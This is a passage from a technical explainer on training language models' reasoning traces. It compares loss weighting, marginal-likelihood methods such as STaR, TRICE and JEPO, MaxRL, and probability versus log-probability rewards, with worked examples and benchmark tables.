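L_s and L_b are the losses on the task-specific tokens and the boilerplate, and τ controls how strongly the weights depend on the losses. If L_s is 0.8 and L_b is 0.3, the task-specific tokens get 62% of the weight at τ = 1 and 73% at τ = 0.5.

Ye and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B averaged 52.5 across four tool-use benchmarks with ordinary fine-tuning, 57.9 with a fixed extra weight on the task-specific tokens and 59.3 with the changing weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 55.4, 57.5 and 60.0. As they made the reweighting stronger, performance rose and then roughly declined. These models are now old, but the result is a reason to doubt that a single λ is the best way to weight a whole trace. A low λ reduces the influence of the few difficult reasoning tokens by the same factor as that of the stock phrases.

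### When the extra loss competes with the decision

Whether the reasoning term helps the decision depends on how their gradients line up. Let g_y be the gradient of the decision loss and g_z the gradient of the reasoning loss. A small step on the weighted loss improves the decision loss only if:

|g_y|² + λ · (g_y · g_z) > 0

If learning the trace also makes the decision easier, the product g_y · g_z is positive and the condition holds for every λ. If the two conflict, λ must be below |g_y|² / |g_y · g_z|. For example, if g_z is ten times as long as g_y and the cosine between them is −0.2, the limit is 0.5. Long traces tend to produce a large g_z, and a nearly certain decision produces a small g_y, so even a mild conflict can require a low weight.

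This condition covers only how the model decides after a given trace, not how it writes the trace, so a higher λ can be worthwhile even if it slows progress on the decision loss. This was the case on Points24, where the model's actions already followed from its thoughts but the thoughts were wrong.

The experiments suggest that an extra loss is most useful when it is hard to tell from the outcome which reasoning was good and a reliable source can supply better reasoning. GTR met both conditions on Points24. On Blackjack, where the model does about as well without thoughts, correcting them added only 1.2 points. Conflict is more likely when the traces contain mistakes or information the model won't have when it acts, which may have been true of the after-the-fact explanations in the tool-use data. A small model may also lack the capacity to fit long free-form reasoning and still act well,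 which is a reason to limit the target to a few slots.

The best value of λ depends on the length of the trace, the units of the decision loss and how the algorithm clips its updates, so a value chosen for one of these systems doesn't carry over to another. Developers have to compare settings by how often the model succeeds on held-out tasks when it writes its own reasoning, because changing λ changes the scale of the training loss and so makes losses at different settings incomparable.

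## How can the answer's likelihood train reasoning that nobody wrote?

Weighting the reasoning tokens is useful only if the data contains reasoning traces. If the data has only questions and answers, the model can write the traces itself. The marginal likelihood of the answer then determines how much each trace should count, and its gradient trains the reasoning tokens.

### How the gradient weights each trace

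The marginal likelihood averages the probability of the correct decision over all the traces the model might write:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The gradient of log p(y | x) is the gradient of this sum divided by the sum itself. The gradient of each product in the sum is the product times the gradient of its logarithm. Together these two rules give:

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ w(z) · [∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z)]

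w(z) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)

By Bayes' rule, w(z) is the *posterior over traces*, the probability of each trace given the question and the correct decision. The bracket contains the gradient of the joint log-likelihood. Maximising the marginal likelihood therefore amounts to joint training on the model's own traces, with each trace weighted by how probable it makes that decision.

In the earlier case with two traces, the posterior probability of trace 1 is 0.63/0.69 ≈ 0.913. Suppose the model chooses between the traces using one raw score, or logit, for each. The gradient of the answer's log-likelihood with respect to a trace's logit is then the trace's posterior probability minus its current probability. For trace 1, this is 0.913 − 0.7 = 0.213.

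| Objective | Direct push on the logit of trace 1 |
|---|---|
| Joint loss, example contains trace 1 | +0.3 |
| Joint loss, example contains trace 2 | −0.7 |
| Decision-only loss | 0 |
| Marginal likelihood | +0.213 |

The joint loss raises the probability of whichever trace the example contains. The marginal likelihood instead favours traces that are more likely to lead to the right answer, and it stops shifting probability between traces once all the traces the model writes are equally likely to do so.

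Computing w(z) exactly requires p(y | x), which is intractable, so practical methods approximate the posterior or replace the objective with one that is easier to estimate.

### Keeping the traces that reach the answer

The simplest approximation is to sample traces and discard those that end in a wrong answer. In 100 attempts at the two-trace question, the model writes trace 1 about 70 times and answers correctly after 63 of them. It writes trace 2 about 30 times and answers correctly after 6. Trace 1 makes up 63 of the 69 correct attempts, or 91.3%, which is its posterior probability.

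*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, built a training loop on this idea:

1. The model sees a few worked examples and writes a trace and an answer for each question.
2. The attempts with correct answers go into the training set.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer and writes a trace leading to it.
4. The model trains on both sets of traces, and the process starts again.

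The last step uses the ordinary joint loss on trace and answer, which *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) writes out. The only difference from supervised fine-tuning is the source of the traces. If one round made the trace probabilities match the correct attempts exactly and left the answer probabilities unchanged, the model would write trace 1 in 91.3% of attempts, and its accuracy would rise from 69% to 84%. A second round would raise it to 89%. Statisticians use the term *expectation-maximisation* for this alternation between estimating the hidden part and refitting the model.

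The loop needs a model that already does better than chance. *STaR* reports that GPT-2 could not get started even on arithmetic, and that with yes-or-no decisions many poor traces pass the filter. Suppose 60% of a model's traces are sound and lead to the right answer 95% of the time, while the other 40% are worthless and leave the model guessing. On a yes-or-no question, 26% of the traces that pass the filter are worthless. If a guess is right only 1% of the time, that share falls to 0.7%. Sampling from the exact posterior would not help, because a yes-or-no answer carries little information about which trace was sound. This is a serious limitation for models that decide only whether to intervene or abstain.

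Phan and colleagues point out that the loop also neglects hard questions. They interpret it as approximately maximising p(y | x) instead of its logarithm. The gradient of p(y | x) equals p(y | x) times the gradient of log p(y | x), so a question the model solves 1% of the time has a hundredth of the weight it would have under the marginal log-likelihood. In their GSM8K experiments, STaR failed to produce a correct trace for about 20% of the training questions.

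### One remembered trace per question

Phan and colleagues' own method, TRICE, keeps hard questions in the training by storing one trace for each question. The model writes the first stored trace from a prompt that may include the correct answer. Each time training returns to the question, the model writes a new trace without seeing the answer. If the new trace leads to the correct answer, it replaces the stored one. Then, if the stored trace is correct, the update makes it more probable.

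This procedure is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which samples from a distribution by making a long series of random moves. The general rule is to accept a new trace with probability p(y | x, new trace) / p(y | x, old trace), or always if that ratio is above 1. In the two-trace case, the chain always accepts a proposed move from trace 2 to trace 1, but accepts the reverse move only 22% of the time (0.2/0.9). In the long run, it spends 91.3% of its steps at trace 1, which matches the posterior. TRICE assumes that each trace fully determines its answer, so the rule reduces to accepting every correct trace.

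If the model solves a question 1% of the time, it gets a new trace for that question about once in 100 visits, but the stored trace contributes to the update at every visit. An old trace may no longer represent what the model would write after further updates. This bias shrinks as the model improves, because it replaces its traces more often.

TRICE can also learn from wrong attempts. If the model is right 90% of the time, a new correct trace gets a weight of 0.1. After a wrong attempt, the stored correct trace keeps its full weight and the wrong trace gets a weight of −0.9. These adjustments leave the average of the gradient estimates unchanged but make the estimates much less noisy once the model is usually right.

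Phan and colleagues tested TRICE with Google's PaLM 2-M model, training only a set of vectors placed before each question. On GSM8K, TRICE reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for STaR and 19.4% for training on answers without traces. Training on human-written traces reached only 58.6%. Phan and colleagues suggest that the ordinary likelihood may emphasise style over substance, because a solution's wording takes far more information to encode than the reasons behind it.

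A simpler method, which samples four traces per question and trains on the correct ones, did better still on GSM8K, reaching 77.9%. But on 27 varied tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, it averaged 64.6% while TRICE averaged 72.8%, so storing traces helps only on some data.

### A second model that sees the answer

A model that never solves a question gives these methods nothing to learn from, unless a prompt containing the answer produces a usable trace. A second model trained to write traces from both the question and the answer could fill the gap. Its traces can train the first model through a lower bound on the marginal likelihood:

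log p(y | x) ≥ average of log p(y | x, z) − KL(second model's traces, first model's traces)

The average is taken over traces from the second model. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are identical. The bound is exact when the second model's traces follow the posterior.

Phan and colleagues tried a related two-model approach before settling on TRICE, and it failed in two ways. Sometimes both models learned to write empty traces. The method weighted each trace by its probability under the first model divided by its probability under the second, and this ratio usually shrinks with every token. If it falls by 1% per token, a 2,000-token trace gets a weight of about two in a billion, so short traces dominate. When careful tuning prevented empty traces, the second model learned to copy the first model's reasoning,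 including its mistakes, and add the correct answer at the end.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* addresses both problems. It replaces the ratio for the whole trace with its average per token (a geometric mean), which would be 0.99 in the example above. This makes the weights less exact but much more stable. It also trains the second model on traces that the first model wrote without seeing the answer, weighted by how often they lead to a correct answer. These traces give the second model less opportunity to learn to leak the answer.

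The experiments started from about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems that already had traces from stronger models. The second model wrote eight new responses to each problem, and the final model trained on the original response and the best new one. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score on mathematics rose from 51.4 with the original traces alone to 55.7, and the average on programming, science and general knowledge rose from 40.4 to 46.1. Qwen3-8B-Base gained about 4 and 5 points on the same two averages. The final model trained on twice as many responses as the baseline, but the extra data probably doesn't explain the gain, because the 4B model's averages fell below the baseline, to 48.2 and 37.8, when the second model did not see the answer.

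Korman calls the second model an *inverse reasoning model* and trains it on the first model's correct traces. The formula for the posterior helps explain why plain likelihood training left this model prone to ignoring the answer. Knowing the answer changes a trace's ideal log-probability by:

log w(z) − log p(z | x) = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x)

Seeing the answer can reduce the ideal loss on a correct trace by at most −log p(y | x). If the model gives the correct answer 59% of the time, this limit is 0.53 nats in total, spread over hundreds of tokens. Even at a 1% success rate, it is 4.6 nats. A model that ignores the answer therefore loses very little likelihood.

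Korman's remedy, the added loss that compares traces leading to correct and incorrect answers, takes this form:

contrast loss = max(1 − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋), 0)

Here ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the inverse model's average log-probabilities per token for the two groups of traces. The loss reaches zero once the average for correct traces is higher by 1 nat per token. Averaging per token keeps long traces from dominating the comparison.

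The main test used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target. Korman first trained Qwen3-0.6B until it stopped improving under GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same question. The inverse model then wrote one trace for each of 40,000 new puzzles. Korman added a trace to the first model's training data only if that model could reach the correct answer from it. The table gives results for hard puzzles, which the starting model solved at most a quarter of the time. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

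| Training on the new puzzles | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| The model's own correct traces | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 75% inverse-model traces, 25% its own | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Further GRPO | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

The starting model failed to solve 17% of the new puzzles in 32 attempts each, and the inverse model produced a working trace for 30% of those unsolved puzzles. Further GRPO gave the best single-attempt results but had to generate new attempts throughout training, whereas the inverse model generated all its traces beforehand.

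Countdown suits the method unusually well because the answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which reveals much of the solution. The gains on GSM8K, where the answer is a single number, were small. Training only on inverse-model traces raised pass@1 on hard GSM8K questions from 0.07 to 0.15, but training on the model's own correct traces gave 0.13. Accuracy on all GSM8K questions fell from 0.82 to 0.76.

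The inverse model can also choose among finished answers by scoring how probable each trace is given its answer. On Countdown puzzles where the 32 attempts included both right and wrong answers, it picked a correct answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, the two methods performed about equally well.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (Sun, Hua and colleagues, 2025) approximates the posterior with a model that sees only the question and an image. The model is trained to write each trace with probability proportional to the joint probability that a fixed reasoning model gives to the trace and the correct answer. In the two-trace case, the trained model would write trace 1 in 91.3% of samples and trace 2 in the rest, which preserves variety. To stop the model drifting into meaningless text, the method discards samples that score too far below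 a teacher's trace, so it still needs some written reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter version improved on its base model by 6.6%.

### A bound from the model's own traces

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, argue against a second model. It is expensive to train, and if it knows the answer, it may invent a justification for any label. The alternative is to use the first model's own traces in the lower bound. The KL term then disappears, leaving:

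log p(y | x) ≥ Σ p(z | x) · log p(y | x, z)

This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. In the earlier two-trace case, the bound is −0.557 and the true value is −0.371. The gap of 0.186 is the KL divergence between the model's distribution over traces and the posterior.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, turned this bound into a training method called JEPO. For a sampled trace z, the gradient has two parts:

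log p(y | x, z) · ∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z)

The first part is reinforcement learning on the trace. Its reward, called a *log-probability reward*, is the log-probability of the reference answer given that trace. The second part is decision-only training after a trace the model has just written. Neither part needs a program to check answers, so the method can also train on long answers such as proofs.

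Maximising the bound differs slightly from maximising the likelihood. In the two-trace case, the bound's gradient on the logit of trace 1 is 0.316, compared with 0.213 for the marginal likelihood, because the bound penalises bad traces more heavily. Training on the bound also favours closing the gap between the bound and the likelihood. *RLP* (2025), which trains models to write a thought before predicting the next piece of ordinary text, shows that this gap closes when every thought gives the same probability of the right continuation. This can happen if the model always writes the same thought, or if it ignores the thought when making its prediction.

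Using several traces at once makes the bound tighter. The model samples n traces, averages the probabilities they give to the answer, and only then takes the logarithm:

n-trace bound = average over groups of log [(p(y | x, z₁) + … + p(y | x, zₙ)) / n]

In the two-trace case, this bound is −0.448 for n = 2 and −0.403 for n = 4, approaching −0.371 as n grows. Each trace's reward is the logarithm of the group's average minus the logarithm of the average without that trace. Suppose a group of four contains trace 1 once and trace 2 three times. Trace 1 raises the group's average from 0.2 to 0.375, so its reward is 0.629. Each copy of trace 2 lowers the average slightly, so its reward is −0.145. With the single-trace bound, the rewards would be 1.504 and −0.501.

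Tang and colleagues used JEPO to train Llama 3.1 models on the MATH dataset, whose short answers a program can check. The four-trace version did better than the single-trace version during training, and on held-out problems it matched reinforcement learning with the checking program. On a second dataset, where the program couldn't check at least 40% of the answers, JEPO did slightly better than reinforcement learning with that program when a language model helped to judge correctness. On mathematical proofs, JEPO gave reference proofs a higher probability than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the researchers did not test whether the model's own proofs were correct.

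The best weight for the decision term depended on the length of the answer. On MATH, a weight between 0 and 0.01 worked best. Tang and colleagues suspect that a larger weight teaches the model to memorise answers even when the trace is poor. On proofs, a weight of about 1 worked much better. A trace for a proof is usually only an outline, so the decision tokens still contain much of the reasoning.

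JEPO also credits only the exact text of the reference answer, although "1/2" and "0.5" may be equally correct. A checking program can accept both, so ordinary reinforcement learning has an advantage when a good checking program exists.

Lee and colleagues apply the single-trace bound to reward models, which score responses so that other models can train on the scores. In their system, LatentRM, a language model writes a critique of several responses. A second network, which starts as a copy of the first, reads the critique and scores each response. The decision is a human ranking of the responses, and the scores determine its probability. For two responses with scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that people prefer the first is e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)). The critique's reward is the log-probability of the human ranking, minus the average for eight critiques of the same responses.

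They compared LatentRM with three alternatives based on the same 4-billion-parameter model:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores without a critique | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Critique that states its own scores | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Critique and scoring network with separate objectives | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 82.8% | 72.1% |

Most of the gain over plain scoring comes from adding a critique. The shared objective adds 1.1 points on one benchmark and 0.2 on the other, and each model was trained only once, so these differences could be chance. LatentRM also did worse than plain scoring on the safety examples in its own test set. But when a critique ranked the responses wrongly, LatentRM's scoring network corrected the ranking more often than the version with separate objectives did. Lee and colleagues think this is because training rewards the critique for being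 informative, whether or not its stated scores are right.

### Dividing by the number of successes

When a program can check the answer, a simple change to reinforcement learning also brings it closer to the marginal likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* calls the resulting method MaxRL. Let p be the *pass rate*, the model's probability of answering a question correctly. Its logarithm expands into an infinite series:

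log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The quantity (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. Taking gradients gives:

∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward uses only the first term. The later terms matter most on hard questions, where one attempt will probably fail but one of many might succeed.

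MaxRL estimates these terms together. For each question, it samples N attempts, adds up the gradients of the correct ones and divides by the number of correct attempts, K, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning divides by N. Correct attempts are samples from the posterior, so averaging over them estimates the marginal-likelihood gradient. Groups with no correct attempts contribute nothing, so the expected result is the series cut off after N terms. Sampling more attempts reduces the noise in both methods, but in MaxRL it also brings the objective closer to the likelihood.

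In practice, MaxRL also subtracts the group's average reward to reduce noise. If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.125. Each correct attempt then has a weight of (1 − 0.125)/0.125, or 7, and each wrong one has a weight of −1. Without the division by 0.125, the weights would be 0.875 and −0.125.

Every method here multiplies the gradient of the pass rate by a factor that depends on how hard the question is:

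| Pass rate | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GRPO | Series cut off after 16 terms | Full log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

GRPO gives extra weight to both very easy and very hard questions because it divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is small at both extremes. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* correctly describes GRPO as biased towards easy questions, and the MaxRL paper correctly describes it as giving hard questions more weight than ordinary reinforcement learning does. For a question with a 1% pass rate, GRPO gives about a tenth of the weight that the log-likelihood gives, and ordinary reinforcement learning gives a hundredth.

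The MaxRL experiments began with image classification, where the exact likelihood is easy to compute. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed exact maximum-likelihood training, while ordinary reinforcement learning barely improved from its low starting accuracy. In a second test, a small transformer learned to solve mazes drawn from a set of one million. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than ordinary reinforcement learning with 128, and with 16 attempts it did better than GRPO with 128.

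A 360-million-parameter model trained on the same GSM8K questions for up to 50 passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly, but it overtook them at around 30 passes and peaked higher. It also preserved more of the model's ability to find a correct answer within several attempts, which the other two methods severely reduced.

The largest test trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, MaxRL had better pass@k than both GRPO and the original model. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the GRPO models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as the MaxRL models to reach the same success rate.

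MaxRL currently works only with right-or-wrong rewards, and it can't learn from a question until at least one attempt succeeds. At a 1% pass rate, a group of 16 attempts contains no success 85% of the time. When only one attempt succeeds, its weight is 15, so a lucky guess with poor reasoning can strongly affect the update.

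## Should a trace be rewarded with the answer's probability or its logarithm?

Rewards based on the reference answer's likelihood let a model learn from a question before any of its attempts succeeds. The model writes a trace, the training software appends the reference answer, and one pass through the network gives p(y | x, z), the probability of that answer given the question and the trace.

A trace's reward can be the answer's probability or its logarithm. Both rank the traces for a question in the same order, but they differ in how strongly they favour the better traces and in how they train the answer.

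### What each reward trains

The gradient of either reward has one part for the reasoning tokens and one for the decision tokens:

probability reward: p(y | x, z) · ∇ log p(z | x) + p(y | x, z) · ∇ log p(y | x, z)

log-probability reward: log p(y | x, z) · ∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z)

The log-probability version is the gradient of JEPO's single-trace bound. In both versions, the gradient combines reinforcement learning on the trace with supervised training on the reference answer. The supervised part arises because the reward depends on the model's weights.

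In the two-trace case, the gradient for the logit of trace 1 is 0.7 × 0.3 times the difference between the two rewards. The probability reward gives 0.21 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.147, less than half the 0.316 from the log-probability reward.

Now suppose the right answer is a thousand times less likely after each trace, with probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.0002. It is still 4.5 times as likely after trace 1 as after trace 2. The push from the log-probability reward depends on the two probabilities only through that ratio, so it is still 0.21 × log 4.5, or 0.316. The push from the probability reward falls to 0.000147.

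Long answers are always this unlikely. If a proof has 300 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.3, the whole proof has a probability of about 10^−157. A trace that raised each token's probability by 1%, to 0.303, would make the proof about 20 times as likely and raise the log-probability reward by about 3. The probability reward would still be almost zero, and so would both parts of its gradient. Rescaling the rewards within a group could in principle restore their size, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers this small to zero.

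The log-probability reward has a different drawback, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* with a trace that ends in "7 apples" when the right answer is 6. The reward trains the model to answer 6 after this trace as strongly as after a good one, because the supervised part always has a weight of 1. They suspect that this teaches the model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. The probability reward gives the supervised part very little weight here, since 6 is improbable after such a trace. In the JEPO experiments on MATH, a weight of at most 0.01 on the supervised part worked best, which supports their concern.

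### Probability rewards on short answers

Zhou and colleagues use the probability reward in a method called VeriFree. If only one answer string counts as correct, VeriFree's gradient estimates have the same average as those from a right-or-wrong reward, but less noise. After trace 1, for example, a right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for 90% of attempts and 0 for the rest, while VeriFree always gives 0.9.

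The VeriFree experiments used Qwen3 base models, trained on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. The comparison method used a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% before training, 65.9% after training with the judge and 67.2% after training with VeriFree. Across three model sizes and two benchmarks, VeriFree performed about as well as the comparison method without needing a second model, scoring between 0.1 points lower and 1.3 points higher.

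The point where the software swaps in the reference answer matters because a tokenizer may split the end of the opening answer tag differently depending on the text that follows. Zhou and colleagues cut the trace just before the tag's final bracket, where the split is always the same. When they cut after the complete tag instead, training became unstable.

Like JEPO, VeriFree gives no direct credit for a correct answer worded differently from the reference. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a mathematics dataset, accuracy improved slightly. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) lets the model answer first and then measures how probable the reference answer is given the model's answer, so a different wording can earn partial credit.

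Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replace the probability of the whole answer with the mean probability of its tokens:

mean-probability reward = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

A trace can be rewarded with the product of the answer's token probabilities or with their mean. If a three-token answer has probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 increases the product fivefold, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, but increases the mean only from 0.537 to 0.55. With the mean, one unexpected word therefore can't reduce the reward to almost nothing, and the reward doesn't shrink toward zero as answers get longer. The disadvantage is that a decisive error in a long answer also lowers the reward only slightly. In an answer of 20 tokens, no single token can change the reward by more than 0.05.

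RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any trace, then sets negative results to zero. The subtraction alone would make no difference in an algorithm that compares traces for the same question, since it lowers all their rewards equally. But with the cut-off at zero, a trace that makes the answer less likely earns the same reward as one that has no effect. RLPR also skips questions whose traces all earn similar rewards.

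RLPR's gradient has no supervised part. The reward applies to the model's whole response, including its answer, so a wrong answer can become more probable if the trace before it made the reference answer unusually likely.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions. The model averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for a right-or-wrong reward from a rule-based checker and 49.4% for their reproduction of VeriFree. When they replaced the mean with the likelihood of the whole answer, accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the 41.4% the model scored before training. Their data included longer answers than VeriFree's, and a single improbable token can dominate the likelihood of a longer answer.

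### Seven methods on the same data

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete comparison. They trained two instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain math problems with short answers, NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs, and Alpaca contains general instructions with mostly long responses.

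The seven methods were the direct-answer loss, a right-or-wrong reward, JEPO, and four rewards that used either the probability of the reference answer or its logarithm, taken over the whole answer or averaged per token. All the likelihood-based methods in this comparison kept the supervised part of the gradient.

They measured accuracy under *greedy decoding*, where the model always chooses its most probable next token, and under sampling, where it chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities. They also measured *perplexity*, which is 1 divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability of a reference-answer token. A perplexity of 1 means the model is completely certain of the reference answer, and a perplexity of 8 means it gives a typical token a probability of 1/8.

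The results for Qwen on MATH, with 32 traces per question and averaged over two runs, were:

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity | Trace length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 | 222 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 | 452 |
| Probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 | 429 |
| Mean probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 | 420 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 | 381 |
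| Mean log-probability | 56.1% | 42.5% | 1.64 | 372 |
| Direct-answer loss | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 | 5 |

All the rewards performed about equally well with greedy decoding. With sampling, the model trained on the log-probability reward scored 11 points lower than the one trained on the right-or-wrong reward, although its perplexity was much better.

The other three combinations of model and short-answer dataset gave similar results. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the log-probability reward changed greedy accuracy by −0.4 to +3.9 points and lowered sampled accuracy by 7 to 13 points. Perplexity was 1.8 to 2.3 with the log-probability reward and 14 to 35 with the right-or-wrong reward.

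Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that raising the right answer's probability from 0 to 0.01 hardly changes a probability reward but enormously increases a log-probability reward. Training on the logarithm therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer.

An invented example shows how the choice of reward affects greedy decoding, sampling and perplexity differently. Suppose a model can narrow a type of question down to two answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. The log-probability reward is highest when the model gives the answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Greedy decoding is then right 60% of the time, but sampling is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, and the perplexity is 1.96. The probability reward is highest when the model puts all the probability on the first answer. At 0.99 and 0.01, greedy decoding is still right 60% of the time and sampling almost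 as often, but the perplexity is 6.3.

With greedy decoding, rewarding the logarithm therefore loses little accuracy and gives more informative probabilities. If the model has to sample its answers, the probability reward or a right-or-wrong reward is better.

Some of the difference in perplexity comes from scoring the answer after only one trace. Averaging the answer's probability over 32 traces before taking the logarithm gives a closer estimate of the marginal likelihood. For Qwen on MATH, this lowers the perplexity for the probability reward from 5.85 to about 2.8. The log-probability reward still gives a lower perplexity, about 1.5.

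JEPO was harder to run efficiently with large groups of traces, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared it with the simple log-probability reward using four traces per question for both. Qwen's greedy accuracy on MATH was 54.0% with JEPO and 51.7% with the log-probability reward, and its sampled accuracy was 42.6% with JEPO and 36.4% with the log-probability reward. JEPO had higher sampled accuracy in all four combinations of model and dataset, but neither method was consistently better under greedy decoding. Kwiatkowski and colleagues concluded that JEPO's extra complexity was not worthwhile in their setting.

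The mean-probability results here conflict with those in *RLPR*, which also sampled its answers. *RLPR* found the mean much better than VeriFree, but here the mean had lower sampled accuracy than the whole-answer probability in all four cases. The averaging itself may not explain the result, because RLPR has no supervised part and filters its questions, and the two studies used different data.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained and tested with exact matching. A more lenient checker might have improved the results for the right-or-wrong reward.

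### When the trace disappears

No simple program can check a proof or a long response, so for these datasets Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted the reference text. Each cell gives the perplexity and then the average trace length in tokens:

| Training | Proofs, Qwen | Proofs, Llama | Alpaca, Qwen | Alpaca, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 / 226 | 3.62 / 474 | 4.04 / 84 | 3.85 / 134 |
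| Probability | 3.27 / 225 | 3.62 / 470 | 3.66 / 17 | 4.84 / 59 |
| Mean probability | 2.78 / 10 | 3.05 / 9 | 2.46 / 15 | 2.59 / 9 |
| Log-probability | 2.77 / 5 | 3.04 / 9 | 2.44 / 17 | 2.56 / 14 |
| Mean log-probability | 2.78 / 9 | 3.06 / 9 | 2.44 / 14 | 2.57 / 14 |
| JEPO | 2.78 / 14 | 3.04 / 34 | 2.45 / 17 | 2.57 / 15 |
| Direct-answer loss | 2.77 / 5 | 3.04 / 5 | 2.44 / 5 | 2.56 / 5 |

The lengths include formatting tokens, so a trace of 5 tokens is effectively empty. On proofs, the models learned nothing from the probability reward, as expected from the arithmetic above. The log-probability reward improved their predictions, but only to the level of the direct-answer loss, and the traces almost disappeared, so reinforcement learning had in effect become direct-answer training.

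On the short-answer datasets, traces also became shorter early in training with the log-probability reward, but their length later recovered. This early drop did not occur with the probability reward or the right-or-wrong reward.

To investigate the drop, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used the untrained models to sample 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions. For a given question, longer traces tended to make the reference answer less likely. On the proofs, this pattern did not show up when they pooled the traces from all the questions. Training would still have favoured shorter traces, because it compares traces for the same question. Plain probabilities showed no correlation with length, because most were too close to zero to differ much.

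This may explain why the traces shrink but not why they fail to recover on long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest two possible reasons:

- Useful long traces may take longer to learn, because it is harder to tell which of their many tokens helped. But this would not explain why only the logarithmic rewards caused a drop on short answers, and penalties for short traces should then have helped.
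- A long answer may give the model enough tokens to reason internally as it writes, so that it doesn't need a separate trace. A short answer leaves little room for this.

How the software scores a proof may also contribute. A model could predict a reference proof well without being able to write one, because it has all the correct earlier steps in its context when it predicts each token. The proof itself therefore provides much of the reasoning that a trace could have added.

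Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to keep the traces long with either a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model or a penalty for every token a trace fell short of a minimum length, with minimums from 100 to 500 tokens. Both penalties kept the traces longer, but the models then predicted the answers less well.

They also considered whether the models weren't used to having a trace before a long answer. The original model predicted proofs better straight after the question than after one of its own traces. They therefore first trained Llama on the decision-only loss, using traces it had written itself, and then started reinforcement learning from this *warm-start* model. Its traces levelled off at 100 to 200 tokens instead of about 5, but its predictions still only matched those of direct-answer training. Training on the decision-only loss had reduced how much a trace worsened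 predictions, but hadn't made the trace useful.

In experiments by Tang and colleagues, however, JEPO eventually predicted proofs better than ordinary fine-tuning did. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, those runs were about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Traces may therefore help with long answers after much more training, but nobody has yet compared short and long runs with otherwise identical settings.

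The studies also report different effects from dividing the log-probability by the answer's length. Tang and colleagues found that JEPO does not work well on proofs with this change, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw little difference with the simple log-probability reward. The difference may come from the formulas. The simple reward scores one trace at a time, so the division shrinks all rewards for a question equally and leaves their relative sizes unchanged. JEPO averages probabilities across traces before taking the logarithm, so the division also changes how much each trace contributes to that average.

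### Different credit for different reasoning tokens

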